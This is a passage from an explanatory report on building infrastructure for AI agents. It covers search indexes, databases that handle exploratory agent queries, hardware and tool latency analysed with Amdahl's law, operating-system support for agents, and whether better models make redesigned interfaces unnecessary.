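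An agent's search fees are often lower than its token costs. Selvam and Ghosh's agent used about 2.5 searches and 57,000 tokens per question. At $5 per thousand searches and $2 per million tokens, the searches would cost a little over one cent and the tokens about eleven. A search tool that gives the model less to read can therefore save more money than one with a lower fee. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) quotes higher search prices, $10 to $30 per thousand at OpenAI and $14 to $35 at Google, which would make the fees a larger share of the total.

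These differences may grow with the size of the collection. *CORE* (2026) presents a search harness that outscored a rival, OpenResearcher, by 3.5 points with GPT-5.4 on the BrowseComp-Plus collection. The lead was 12.3 points with 553 million documents to search.

### Is an ordinary index enough?

Even if all of this is true, search may not need rebuilding, because an agent may need only a conventional index and a sensible way for programs to query it. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) provide the best evidence for this view in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*. They retested BM25 on the BrowseComp-Plus questions, with two changes.

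The first change was to BM25's settings. One controls how much repeated words add to a document's score, and the other corrects for the document's length. Hsu and colleagues chose values to suit the documents in this collection, which average more than 5,000 words. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that settings meant for long documents raised another agent's accuracy by 71 percent, so the earlier comparison probably understated BM25's performance.

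They also replaced the single search function with three. The first runs a search, stores up to 1,000 ranked documents and shows the model extracts from the top five. The second lets the model look further down the stored list without searching again, and the third opens part of a chosen document. The model can therefore explore many results without filling its context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

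| Search tool for GPT-5 | Correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, one search function | 58.3% | $400 |
| Embeddings, one search function | 73.0% | $361 |
| Tuned BM25, three functions | 74.6% | $95 |

The accuracy figures for the older systems are slightly higher than Chen and colleagues' because Hsu and colleagues used a different model to mark the answers. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 83.1 percent with the tuned BM25. Some of the saving came from a five-minute limit per question and from discounts on repeated input. Hsu and colleagues did not try embeddings with the three functions, so an embedding index might still do better. But a well-tuned word index was good enough to compete, and *SAGE* (2026) likewise found BM25 ahead of two embedding methods on short-answer questions.

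*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed the index altogether, letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the raw files with command-line tools such as grep, which finds lines containing a given piece of text. Accuracy on the same 830 questions rose from 69 percent with an embedding index to 80 percent, and the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The agent could combine conditions, check an exact phrase and read only the lines around it. In many of the cases where only the command-line agent succeeded, the agent using the index had found at least one of the right documents but failed to use it.

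However, the method works badly on large collections. When Li and colleagues increased the collection to 400,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of 100 questions fell to 37.5 percent and the agent made 122 tool calls per question. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern on a simulated company's files. On the smallest collection, browsing the files did slightly better than BM25 but used 39 times as many tokens. BM25 overtook browsing when the collection reached about 10 million tokens, and at 601 million it scored 50.5 to browsing's 30.7. The web is far larger, so agents will still need an index to search it.

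AI agents mostly don't need a new kind of search index. A formula from the 1990s can still find the evidence, but agents do much better with an interface that lets them look far down the ranking, read selectively and check exact wording. A company can add these functions without rebuilding its index. It can also store the answers to common queries, which cut the response time for repeated queries from 4.6 seconds to 1.5 in *Decoupling Search from Reasoning*.

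### Databases and agentic speculation

Most programs query a database in a language called SQL, and their developers know its tables in advance. An agent facing an unfamiliar database first has to list the tables, look at sample rows and try out parts of an answer. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, call this mix of exploring and guessing "agentic speculation" in *Supporting Our AI Overlords*. They expect it could become the largest source of work for databases.

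In one of two small studies, GPT-4o-mini made 50 independent attempts at each problem in BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into SQL queries. A database carries out each query by following a plan, which is a series of operations such as scanning a table, filtering rows and joining two tables. Across the 50 attempts, distinct pieces of these plans often made up less than 10 to 20 percent of the total. The attempts therefore duplicated much of each other's work, but making more of them still raised the success rate.

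In the other study, OpenAI's o3 made two attempts at each of 22 tasks that involved combining data from two databases, and got about half right. It sent an average of 12.7 SQL queries per attempt, of which only about one was meant to answer the whole question. With hints from a human expert, such as which column held the relevant information, the average fell to 10.4 queries.

Liu and colleagues propose a database that takes advantage of these patterns. An agent would send a "probe" of one or more queries, with a brief in ordinary language stating the agent's goal, its progress and how exact the answer must be. The database would select which queries to run and how precisely. If an agent needs only a rough comparison of sales on the two US coasts, for example, the database could check two states on each coast. It would run operations shared by several queries only once, and store information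 it gathers in a memory that later agents can search.

The database would also send back advice. If a query for "CA" finds nothing because the table spells out "California", a helper agent inside the database would explain this. The design would also let agents try out changes to data in separate branches. An agent looking for a replacement crew for a delayed flight might try many versions of the schedule, one per branch, and discard all but one. The branches would share unchanged data, so the database would not need a full copy for each. At Neon, a database company, agents already created 20 times as many branches as people did and undid changes 50 times as often.

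### One question, 650 queries

Liu and colleagues use the example of a company that wants to know why its profits on coffee beans in Berkeley fell. An analyst who knows the tables might need five queries. An agent that sends as many queries as o3 does on average would send about 13. If the company sets 50 such agents to work separately and picks the best answer, the database receives about 650 queries.

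If each query involves four operations, the analyst's queries require 20 and the agents' require 2,600. Suppose 15 percent of the agents' operations are distinct, in line with the BIRD result. The database then runs 390 operations, still nearly 20 times the analyst's load, and reuses the results for the other 2,210. The expert's hints would reduce the agents' queries from 650 to about 530, a much smaller reduction in this example than the 85 percent from sharing.

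The five queries and four operations are assumptions, and the actual time saved could be smaller. Liu and colleagues counted pieces of query plans without measuring how long each one takes, and a few slow joins can take up most of the running time. Their figure of about 15 percent also comes from one model's repeated attempts at the same SQL problem. Queries from agents that explore in different ways would overlap less.

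Some of the proposed benefits don't require a new database. Liu and colleagues tested their hints by adding them to the model's prompt, which any harness can do today. Neon and Amazon's Aurora already make branches that share unchanged data, although Liu and colleagues think they fall well short of supporting thousands of simultaneous branches. Sharing work between agents is harder to add from outside the database, because each agent sees only its own queries. It requires changing the database or putting a layer in front of it that receives every agent's queries.

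Liu and colleagues describe an architecture but have not tested a complete system. They acknowledge that a shared memory could reveal one user's information to another user's agent, or mislead agents after the tables change. If an approximate answer is too rough, the agent will ask again, and the extra queries may take more computation than the approximation saved.

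## Chips, operating systems and the time agents lose to slow tools

A better interface reduces the number of steps in a task, but how long each step takes depends on the machines that run it. An agent's model normally runs on one kind of machine and its tools on another. If engineers make models much faster without speeding up the tools, the tools will become the main cause of delay.

### Two kinds of machine

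Models run on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which companies first sold for drawing images. An accelerator needs fast memory to hold the model. A large model is spread across many accelerators, so it also needs a fast network to connect them. Most of these chips sit in large data centres, which makes them a possible point of control over AI.

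Tools use ordinary processors (CPUs), memory and file systems. When a coding agent runs a test, for example, the harness starts the test program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps mistakes from damaging anything outside it. Most sandboxes are containers, packages that hold a program and all the files it needs.

*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a remote model with local tools. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI send text to a model in the provider's data centre, then read files, edit code and run tests on the user's own computer or a rented one. In each round, that computer waits for the model to choose an action, and the model can't continue the task until the computer returns a result. On three sets of coding tasks, Choi and colleagues' agent averaged between 7 and 37 rounds per task.

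### Dally's plan for faster models

At Nvidia's GTC conference in March 2026, Bill Dally, the chip company's chief scientist, described how models could run much faster. Computer Weekly (2026) reported his conversation there with Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Both companies already use AI in chip design, but Dally's main proposals concerned memory and networking.

Memory speed matters because a model writes one token at a time, and for each token the accelerator chips have to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose the weights needed for one token fill 100 gigabytes and a chip can read 10 terabytes per second. Reading them takes a hundredth of a second, so the chip can write at most 100 tokens a second for one user. Writing 10,000 tokens a second leaves only 100 microseconds for each token. A hundred of these chips could read the weights in that time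 if each held a hundredth of them. With memory ten times as fast, ten chips would be enough.

Dally wants to speed up memory by stacking it on top of the GPU. He said a low-precision multiplication and addition uses about 10 femtojoules, while fetching the numbers from external memory uses about 1,000 times as much. Most of that energy goes on moving each bit across the memory chip to the GPU's connections, and stacking shortens that distance. Dally expects about ten times the bandwidth (the amount of data moved per second) for the same power, which requires the energy per bit to fall about tenfold.

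Dividing a model among chips creates another delay, because the chips must exchange partial results before any of them can continue. If a model has 100 layers and the chips exchange results twice per layer, each token needs 200 exchanges. At 10,000 tokens a second, that leaves 500 nanoseconds for each exchange and the calculation that goes with it. Dally said communication causes most of the delay in systems optimised for fast responses.

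Nvidia is therefore experimenting with simpler routers that carry 200 gigabits per second instead of 400. The slower signal needs less processing and error correction, and Dally hopes to get the delay in each router below 50 nanoseconds. The design gives up bandwidth to reduce latency, the time a message takes to arrive. A 1,000-byte message takes 20 nanoseconds to send at 400 gigabits per second and 40 at 200, so it arrives sooner if the simpler router saves more than 20 nanoseconds. A message a thousand times as large takes 20 microseconds longer to send on the slower link, so it would probably arrive sooner on the faster one. The design suits small, frequent messages, such as those that chips exchange for each token when a model is divided among them.

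Dally said that with such routers he could see "relatively big models" running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. He was describing a goal, and Nvidia would profit from selling the hardware. Some related products are closer to market. NVIDIA (2026) announced in its conference updates that Amazon's cloud service would install its Groq 3 chips, which are designed to run models with very low latency, along with more than a million GPUs.

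Making a model write tokens 50 times as fast may speed up its responses by less than that, because it also has to read the input and its request may wait in a queue. In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 32 agent sessions at once on a busy server, and the slowest 5 percent of requests queued for at least 7.9 seconds.

### Slow tools and Amdahl's law

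At the same session, Dean argued that delays in starting tools such as compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, would matter a great deal once agents worked much faster than people. Human developers rarely worry about these delays. "We're going to need to start to reengineer the tools," he said, according to *What's coming next for LLMs and AI agents?* (2026). He thought this had already begun with coding tools and that business software should follow, so that agents could work on spreadsheets and documents through code. Dean left Google in August 2026, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026).

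Suppose a compiler takes one second to start. A programmer who compiles every ten minutes loses less than 0.2 percent of the time to it. An agent whose model runs for two seconds between compilations loses a third of its time. If the model becomes 50 times faster, it runs for only 0.04 seconds, but the full cycle shrinks only from 3 seconds to 1.04, and the compiler takes up 96 percent of it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, applied similar reasoning to databases in his speech at the conference. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026), he predicts that AI will use databases much faster than people do, so databases must speed up too. He said the food company Nestlé could update its records of orders and deliveries five times faster and at 83 percent lower cost by using GPUs. This is a vendor's example and did not involve agents, but it shows that hardware can shorten some tool time as well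 as model time.

These examples follow Amdahl's law, which engineers usually apply to programs that run on several processors. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. If processors can share 80 percent of a task, four of them make it only 2.5 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than five times faster, because the remaining 20 percent takes as long as before.

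For an agent, let the original task last one unit of time. Tool time, which includes running tools and starting their environments, takes up a share t. The model takes up the rest, 1 − t. If the model becomes s times faster and the tools stay the same, the new duration is:

t + (1 − t)/s

The speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / (t + (1 − t)/s)

As s grows, the model's part shrinks towards zero and the duration approaches t, so the speed-up can't exceed 1/t. A ceiling of two to three times, for example, means tools took between a third and a half of the original time.

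Suppose a coding task lasts ten minutes and t is 0.39, the average share Choi and colleagues measured for coding. If the model writes 200 tokens a second now, Dally's lower target of 10,000 would make it 50 times faster. The table also shows what happens if engineers make the tools five times faster.

| Change | Model time | Tool time | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 366 s | 234 s | 600 s | 1 |
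| Tools 5 times faster | 366 s | 47 s | 413 s | about 1.5 |
| Model 50 times faster | 7 s | 234 s | 241 s | about 2.5 |
| Both | 7 s | 47 s | 54 s | about 11 |

The case for redesigning tools gets stronger as models get faster. With today's model, making tools five times faster saves about three minutes of a ten-minute task, which may not justify rebuilding them. With the faster model, the same speedup cuts the task from four minutes to less than one.

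### How much time do tools take?

Dean's argument depends on the size of t. Neither press account of the session gives a figure, but four studies have measured t or something close to it.

In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) ran five kinds of agent on two computers, one with a much faster GPU than the other. The models had at most 32 billion parameters. Two of the five authors work for Intel, which sells CPUs and so has an interest in showing that CPUs matter.

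Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded 144 runs of the coding agent Claude Code on real software problems. Of these, 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 through the cloud and 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU. Unlike the other studies, this one reports the time needed to start the sandbox and the harness.

Park and colleagues built Aries, which records every stage of an agent's work. They tested three harnesses on 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks, covering coding, command-line work and research. They ran each task five times with a Qwen3.6 model on a single GPU. Choi and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, a remote model, on seven benchmarks.

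In the table, the ceiling is 1/t, the greatest speed-up that a faster model could give without faster tools.

| Study | Work | Tool time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, slower GPU | Coding | 25–38% | 2.6–4.0 |
| Raj and colleagues, faster GPU | Coding | up to 65% | 1.5 |
| Raj and colleagues, slower GPU | Questions on a large document collection | 81–83% | 1.2 |
| Raj and colleagues, slower GPU | Mathematics with an online calculator | about 12% | about 8 |
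| Zheng and colleagues | Coding, with start-up | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Coding, after start-up | 20–35% | 2.9–5.0 |
| Park and colleagues | Coding, command-line work and research | 13–48% | 2.1–7.7 |
| Choi and colleagues | Coding | 39% | 2.6 |
| Choi and colleagues | Questions on a document collection | 62% | 1.6 |
| Choi and colleagues | Web search, with outside web services | about 60% | 1.7 |

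For coding, most of the ceilings lie between about 1.5 and 5, so even an infinitely fast model would leave these agents with a large part of their present waiting time. The size of that part varies a lot, and what a redesign should change depends on why it varies.

One reason is start-up, which took 31 to 48 percent of the total task time in Zheng and colleagues' runs, compared with 13 to 24 percent for running tools. Before a container could start, the software had to change the ownership of the files in it, which took longer for larger containers. The files for one task averaged 3.5 gigabytes, about seven times as much as for a typical small cloud service. An operator could avoid much of this delay by preparing sandboxes in advance, which weakens the argument for redesign. Removing start-up time would raise the ceiling from less than 2 to between 2.9 and 5.

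Another reason is the speed of the model. On Raj and colleagues' slower GPU, tools took 25 to 38 percent of the coding agent's time, but on the faster GPU they took up to 65 percent. If the tools ran equally fast on both computers, a rise from 38 to 65 percent would mean the model had become three times faster but the task only 1.7 times faster, an example of Amdahl's law on existing hardware. The comparison is rough because the computers also had different CPUs. For an agent that summarised web pages, the share of time spent on summarising was slightly lower on the computer with the faster GPU.

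The tools also differ. Raj and colleagues' document agent compared each question with every document in a 115-gigabyte collection, which helps explain why searching took over 80 percent of the time. Methods that check only the most likely documents are faster but can miss relevant ones. In a chemistry workload, calculating the shapes of large molecules took 85 percent of the time on one computer and 88 percent on the other. The faster GPU made almost no difference to the total time.

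Studies also count different things as tools. In web search, the software on Choi and colleagues' machine took only 10.5 percent of the time, while outside web services took another 49 percent. If only local tools count, the ceiling on the overall speedup from a faster model is above 9 times. If the web services also take the same time however fast the model runs, the ceiling is 1.7 times. The agent's operator can rebuild local tools but can't make other companies' servers respond faster. Zheng and colleagues count work that one agent hands to another as tool time, although much of that time is spent running a model.

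The time spent on tools varies widely around the average. Excluding start-up, tools took anywhere from 0 to 86 percent of the time in Zheng and colleagues' individual runs. Park and colleagues found that most tool calls were short but a few were extremely long. A faster model would therefore speed up some tasks a lot and others very little.

All four studies used small or fast models. A larger model that reasons for longer before each action would lower the tool share and raise the ceiling. Hardware like Dally's would raise the share again. The table is therefore better evidence about fast agents than about the strongest models of late 2026.

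### How much of tool time is waste?

Only part of the time agents lose to slow tools comes from interface mismatch. A test, for example, takes time because the computer has to run the program being tested, and a person would wait just as long for the result.

Zheng and colleagues report that commands in the Bash shell, a standard way of typing instructions to a computer, took 81 percent of tool time with Haiku and 99 percent with GLM. Tests made up 73 percent of Bash time with Haiku and 45 percent with GLM, or roughly 59 and 44 percent of all tool time. Installing software packages took about another tenth of Bash time. Reading or editing a file took less than half a second per call, so rebuilding the file tools would save little.

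Some of the testing was unnecessary. In 85 percent of the Haiku runs and 97 percent of the GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one GLM run did so 56 times. These loops took 7 percent of the total time with Haiku and 21 percent with GLM. A test tool that reran only the tests affected by a change would save some of this time. A model that made fewer mistakes would also save some, even with the same tools.

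Dean's example of a slow-starting compiler therefore covers only part of the problem. Engineers can cut start-up delays by leaving a tool running between calls. To shorten long tests, they need faster processors, more processors working at once, or ways to run fewer tests. Nvidia, best known for GPUs, has announced a CPU called Vera as part of its new platform for agents. It says a later CPU, Rosa, is for moving "data, tools and tokens" efficiently.

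### Operating systems for agents

An operating system decides which program runs when, how much memory it gets and what it may access. AIOS, an early design for agents, applied this idea to language models. According to Lin and colleagues, it treats the model as the kernel, the central part of an operating system, and adds a scheduler, a context manager and a memory manager. Many agents can then share a model the way many programs share a processor. Later proposals keep the existing operating system and change parts of it.

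*LUMOS* uses accessibility data to give agents a machine-readable interface alongside the visible one. When the text editor Notepad is open, for example, the model receives a short record instead of a picture. The record lists element A2 as a document called "Text editor", along with its screen coordinates and the word it contains, "hello". The model replies with one action, such as typing a sentence into A2. LUMOS checks the action, carries it out in the visible window and sends an updated record.

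The model chooses from a short list of general actions, such as clicking, dragging, typing and pressing a key. It can also choose "finish", because a model with no way to stop may keep rewriting a completed text. A person must confirm risky actions, such as sending an email. LUMOS still needs screenshots for programs whose accessibility descriptions are poor or missing.

LUMOS should save model time, because a short record is easier to interpret than a screenshot. It doesn't make Notepad open sooner or a test run faster, so if it works as intended, tools will take up a larger share of the total time. The number of rounds may also stay high, since the model sees a new record after every action. The paper demonstrates the system with Notepad and Windows Search, and proposes experiments to compare it with screenshots on success, time and tokens.

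Zheng and colleagues' system, AgentCgroup, deals with how agents share a computer. A coding agent uses only about 185 megabytes of memory while it waits for the model, but running a test can suddenly require several gigabytes. In one run, an agent averaged 264 megabytes and peaked at 4,060 before dropping back within seconds. Linux, the operating system on most servers, normally sets one memory limit for a whole container. A limit high enough for the peak leaves over 90 percent of the reserved memory unused. If the limit is near the average, Linux stops the agent's processes during a burst, and the agent loses all the context it has built up.

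AgentCgroup gives each tool call its own resource limit, and the agent states in advance what the call is likely to need. Small programs inside the kernel monitor memory use for bursts and can slow a call down within microseconds, whereas ordinary monitoring software may react only after a burst has ended. Unlike an ordinary program, an agent whose call runs short of memory can also try a different method, such as running fewer tests at a time. In a preliminary test with several agents competing for memory, AgentCgroup reduced the 95th-percentile delay for the high-priority agent's operations by 29 percent.

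AgentCgroup mainly lets more agents share one computer without disturbing each other. It doesn't make a test run faster on an otherwise idle machine. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory can hold only 32 to 64 agents if it reserves the peak memory each one needs, while more than 60 percent of its CPU capacity stays idle. Between bursts, 64 agents together need only about 12 gigabytes.

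An operator could also suspend a sandbox while the model is thinking. Park and colleagues examined 100 agent sandboxes at a commercial platform over an eight-hour working day and found them mostly idle, with short bursts of activity. But suspending a sandbox means saving its state and restoring it later, and current methods have too much overhead to do this often. Reducing that overhead would be an operating-system improvement that neither a faster model nor a better web interface could replace.

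### Parallel agents and overlapping work

Amdahl's law, as used above, describes one agent doing one task. A company with a thousand separate bugs to fix may care more about how many it fixes per day. It can run many agents at once, so that some use the model while others wait for tools. The company then fixes more bugs per day, although each one takes as long as before. Parallel agents help much less when each step depends on the result of the last.

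Slow tools can also reduce total output, because a waiting agent still occupies resources. The accelerators store intermediate results for all the text in an agent's context so the model doesn't have to process it again. Park and colleagues found that 25 gigabytes of memory could hold these results for more than 176 ordinary conversations but only 40 agents, whose contexts were much longer. If an agent waits a minute for a test, the system can keep its results in memory, which leaves less room for others, or discard them and recalculate them later.

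Some waiting can overlap with useful work. For example, a model can request several independent tools at once, and the harness can run them together. Raj and colleagues cite an earlier system that started tools while the model was still writing its request, which cut total time by up to 38.8 percent. In their own experiments, they divided batches of tasks into smaller groups so that the CPU could work on one group while the GPU worked on another. The median task in a batch finished up to 1.7 times faster.

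If the tools and model could run at the same time throughout, a single task would take as long as the slower of the two. With t at 0.39 and today's model, perfect overlap would make the task about 1.6 times faster, because the model's work takes 61 percent of the original time. With an infinitely fast model, the tools would still take 39 percent of the original time, so the task would be about 2.6 times faster, the same limit as without overlap. To exceed that limit, engineers have to shorten the tool work or do some of it before the task begins, for example by preparing a sandbox in advance.

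The formula can even be too optimistic, because it assumes that tools take the same time however fast the model responds. Choi and colleagues found that when several agents share a machine, faster model responses make their tool calls coincide more often, so the tools compete for the CPU and slow each other down. Adding processor cores helped only when the agents were waiting for local tools. For CPU-heavy tasks, limiting how many tools could run at once and allocating CPU time by type of task made agents up to 5.4 times faster. These scheduling changes, which needed no new tools or chips, cut the average time over a mixture of tasks by up to 32 percent.

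### Waiting for people and experiments

The slowest part of a task may be waiting for a person, rather than for the model or a tool. Lin and colleagues cite a report in which engineers said they used AI for about 60 percent of their work but could fully delegate only 0 to 20 percent of tasks. For the rest, a person has to give instructions, answer questions or check the result.

If a developer spends 30 minutes reviewing the result of the ten-minute coding task, the whole job takes 40 minutes. With a model 50 times faster and tools five times faster, the agent finishes in 54 seconds, an elevenfold speed-up. The job still takes almost 31 minutes, so it is only 1.3 times faster overall. The developer could review faster with better tools for checking code, or skip the review and accept more mistakes.

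Physical experiments set a similar limit. An agent can calculate the likely shape of a molecule more quickly on a faster processor, but a chemist still has to let a reaction run to find out whether it works. If the reaction takes a day, reducing the agent's planning from ten minutes to one saves less than 1 percent of the total time. Better planning can still help, because one well-chosen experiment may make several others unnecessary.

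## Whether better models make the redesign unnecessary

Faster chips and tools help an agent however good its model is. The case for new interfaces is less certain, because models keep getting better at using interfaces made for people. Under Premise 2, redesign removes the problems caused by interface mismatch and better models alone do not. But if models improve enough, they will soon make a site's second interface for agents unnecessary.

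### The bitter lesson

This objection takes its name from Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use growing computing power end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. Sutton describes how researchers have repeatedly built what they know into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a rival approach that relies on more search and learning overtakes it.

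Most chess researchers, for example, had tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with hand-coded knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton argues that researchers tend to plan as if computing power were fixed, although it grows enormously in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Building an agent-facing interface fits this pattern if its main purpose is to let the model act without understanding the page. A site's developers could spend a year writing functions for its calendars and menus, and finish just as models become able to use those calendars and menus easily.

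*The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) applies the lesson to agents. Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, had expected that people would need to design how agents work together. He now thinks this was a mistake, because agents can organise themselves. He gives two earlier examples of design work that better models made unnecessary. Companies built elaborate systems to feed models the right information, until models learned to look for it. People wrote long chains of prompts to lead a model through a task, until newer models planned the steps better. The first example matches the search results above, where strong models did well with a formula from the 1990s or a plain file search.

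Agents can also complete tasks through services that nobody has adapted for them. Mollick's personal agent, Meta's Muse, found that an airline credit was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to request an extension. He expects agents like this to overwhelm customer-service departments through voice and chat channels made for people.

But Sutton's argument doesn't apply to every kind of redesign. He was writing about knowledge that researchers build into an AI system, whereas a website or database is part of the world that the system acts on. His chess example involved new infrastructure, since he credits special hardware as well as search. His argument is therefore a better case against giving models hand-written guidance than against building them faster machines.

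### The Semantic Web

There has already been one large attempt to make web pages readable by machines. In *The Semantic Web*, a 2001 *Scientific American* article, Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila imagined software agents arranging physiotherapy for a woman whose son and daughter would drive her to appointments. The agents look for clinics that take her insurance, have good ratings and are within 20 miles of her home, then match the available appointments to her children's schedules.

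For this to work, publishers had to restate the facts on their pages in a form that programs could process. Each fact would have three parts, such as "this clinic", "accepts" and "this insurance plan". Web addresses would serve as identifiers, so that two sites could refer to the same plan. Publishers would also link their pages to ontologies, which are shared vocabularies with rules for drawing conclusions. For instance, a rule that every physiotherapist is a health-care provider would let a program include physiotherapists when it searched for providers.

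Under the plan, publishers such as clinics gained little from annotating their pages until agents existed to read them, and developers had little reason to build the agents until many pages were annotated. Sites also used different vocabularies, let their annotations go out of date, or had an incentive to lie in them. In 2006 Berners-Lee and two colleagues conceded that the idea remained largely unrealised. Annotation was more successful when publishers benefited quickly. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched Schema.org, a common vocabulary that helped search engines show details such as prices and ratings beside sites' links, and many sites adopted it.

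Language models then learned to read pages without annotations. Training to predict the next word in huge quantities of ordinary text led them to treat "most major plans welcome" and "we take your insurance" as similar statements, though no publisher had marked them as such. ClawBeat's *The agentic web is here* (2026), a machine-written summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, says this bypasses the Semantic Web's failed requirement for manual annotation, and that models can now also interpret the visual parts of a page.

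This is the best precedent for the objection, because a general method did what decades of hand annotation had not. But it mostly concerns reading, and a model can't read a fact that the page omits, such as the penalty for cancelling a ticket. Duffel's refund field includes that penalty when the airline provides it. The field is effectively a Semantic Web annotation, and it exists because companies make money by selling flights through Duffel.

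### Coding agents with fewer tools

Programming offers a more recent test, because developers first built a special interface for coding agents and later removed most of it.

*SWE-agent* (2024), from researchers at Princeton, introduced an "agent-computer interface." Agents could already use a standard Linux shell, but they often got lost in long outputs or damaged files while editing them. SWE-agent added a file viewer that showed 100 lines at a time, search commands that returned at most 50 results, and an editor that rejected any change that broke the program's syntax. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 percent with the interface and 11 percent with the shell alone. The score with the interface fell to 12.7 percent when the viewer showed whole files and to 15 percent without the syntax check.

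In July 2025 the same team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code. It has no viewer, search commands or editor. The model writes one shell command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the conversation, and this repeats. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked, and with later models it solved more than 74 percent. The developers said they had once emphasized special tools, but more capable models had made much of this unnecessary.

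The 2024 and 2025 scores come from different sets of problems, so the rise doesn't show how much the interface matters. The gap between the two designs is more informative. The special interface raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by seven points. With Claude Sonnet 4, the full SWE-agent solved about 67 percent of SWE-bench Verified, only about two points more than the mini version.

Wang and colleagues also regard interfaces like SWE-agent's as transitional. They expected the software itself to be redesigned next, but coding agents instead returned to the ordinary shell.

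Even a strong model sometimes needs more than a minimal harness. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7 percent with a neutral one. However, a developer can rewrite a harness without any change to websites or operating systems.

The dispute in 2026 over MCP and command-line tools raised the same issue. Critics of MCP argued that descriptions of its functions take up context before the agent has done anything, while models have already learned common shell commands in training. An agent can also chain commands, so that one filters the output of another and only the final result enters the model's context. MCP's defenders replied that a shell gives an agent very broad powers, that many chat apps don't have a shell, and that MCP provides a standard way to connect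 to a service and log in.

Both sides could cite the comparisons described earlier, in which the command line did better on business software and MCP did better in a simulated shop. The two approaches have also become more similar. In November 2025 Anthropic, which created MCP, recommended letting agents call MCP functions by writing code, and gave an example in which this reduced token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

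Agents' success with the command line supports both sides of the argument over redesign. Engineers made the command line for people long ago, so agents didn't need a new interface. But it also uses text and named commands, much like the interfaces that advocates of redesign want. If a program has only a graphical interface, someone still has to add a command or an API before an agent can use it with text commands.

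### How well agents use screens

Many services can be used only through windows and buttons, and agents have become much better at using them. OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, contains 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. In the original study, people completed about 72 percent of them and the best model about 12 percent. By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). The human score comes from the uncorrected version, so the comparison is approximate, but the model's lead is large. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that specialised agents can complete nearly all the simpler tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark for phones.

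Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for the objection. The company, which tests AI models, gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents could see only screenshots and could use only clicks, typing and similar input. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98 percent. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involved following a drawn line, and all three scored above 99.5 percent on the other 50. Terra, Opus and three other models lost no points through errors in clicking, typing or saving.

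This undermines the claim by Jiang and colleagues that long chains of small actions cause errors no matter how good the model is. Artificial Analysis tried several ways of making the tasks harder, but none produced fair tasks that separated the best models by their skill with a browser. Still, the tasks used some of the world's most familiar programs, and the agents did not have to deal with CAPTCHAs or badly built online shops.

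Longer tasks are harder for agents. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the original tasks. In one, an agent filing an expense claim has to learn an old reimbursement site from a tutorial, find the right amount on messy receipts, check the orders against email and bank records, react to a message that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and scored 54.8 percent with partial credit. The agents handled individual actions well, but they forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. An interface built for agents wouldn't directly fix most of these faults.

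Scores on the new benchmark are already rising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 percent for that model and 65.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial-credit scores. If so, the matching figure for Opus is 54.8 percent. In OpenAI's simulations, the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40, so a better model also reduced the delay without any change to the programs it used.

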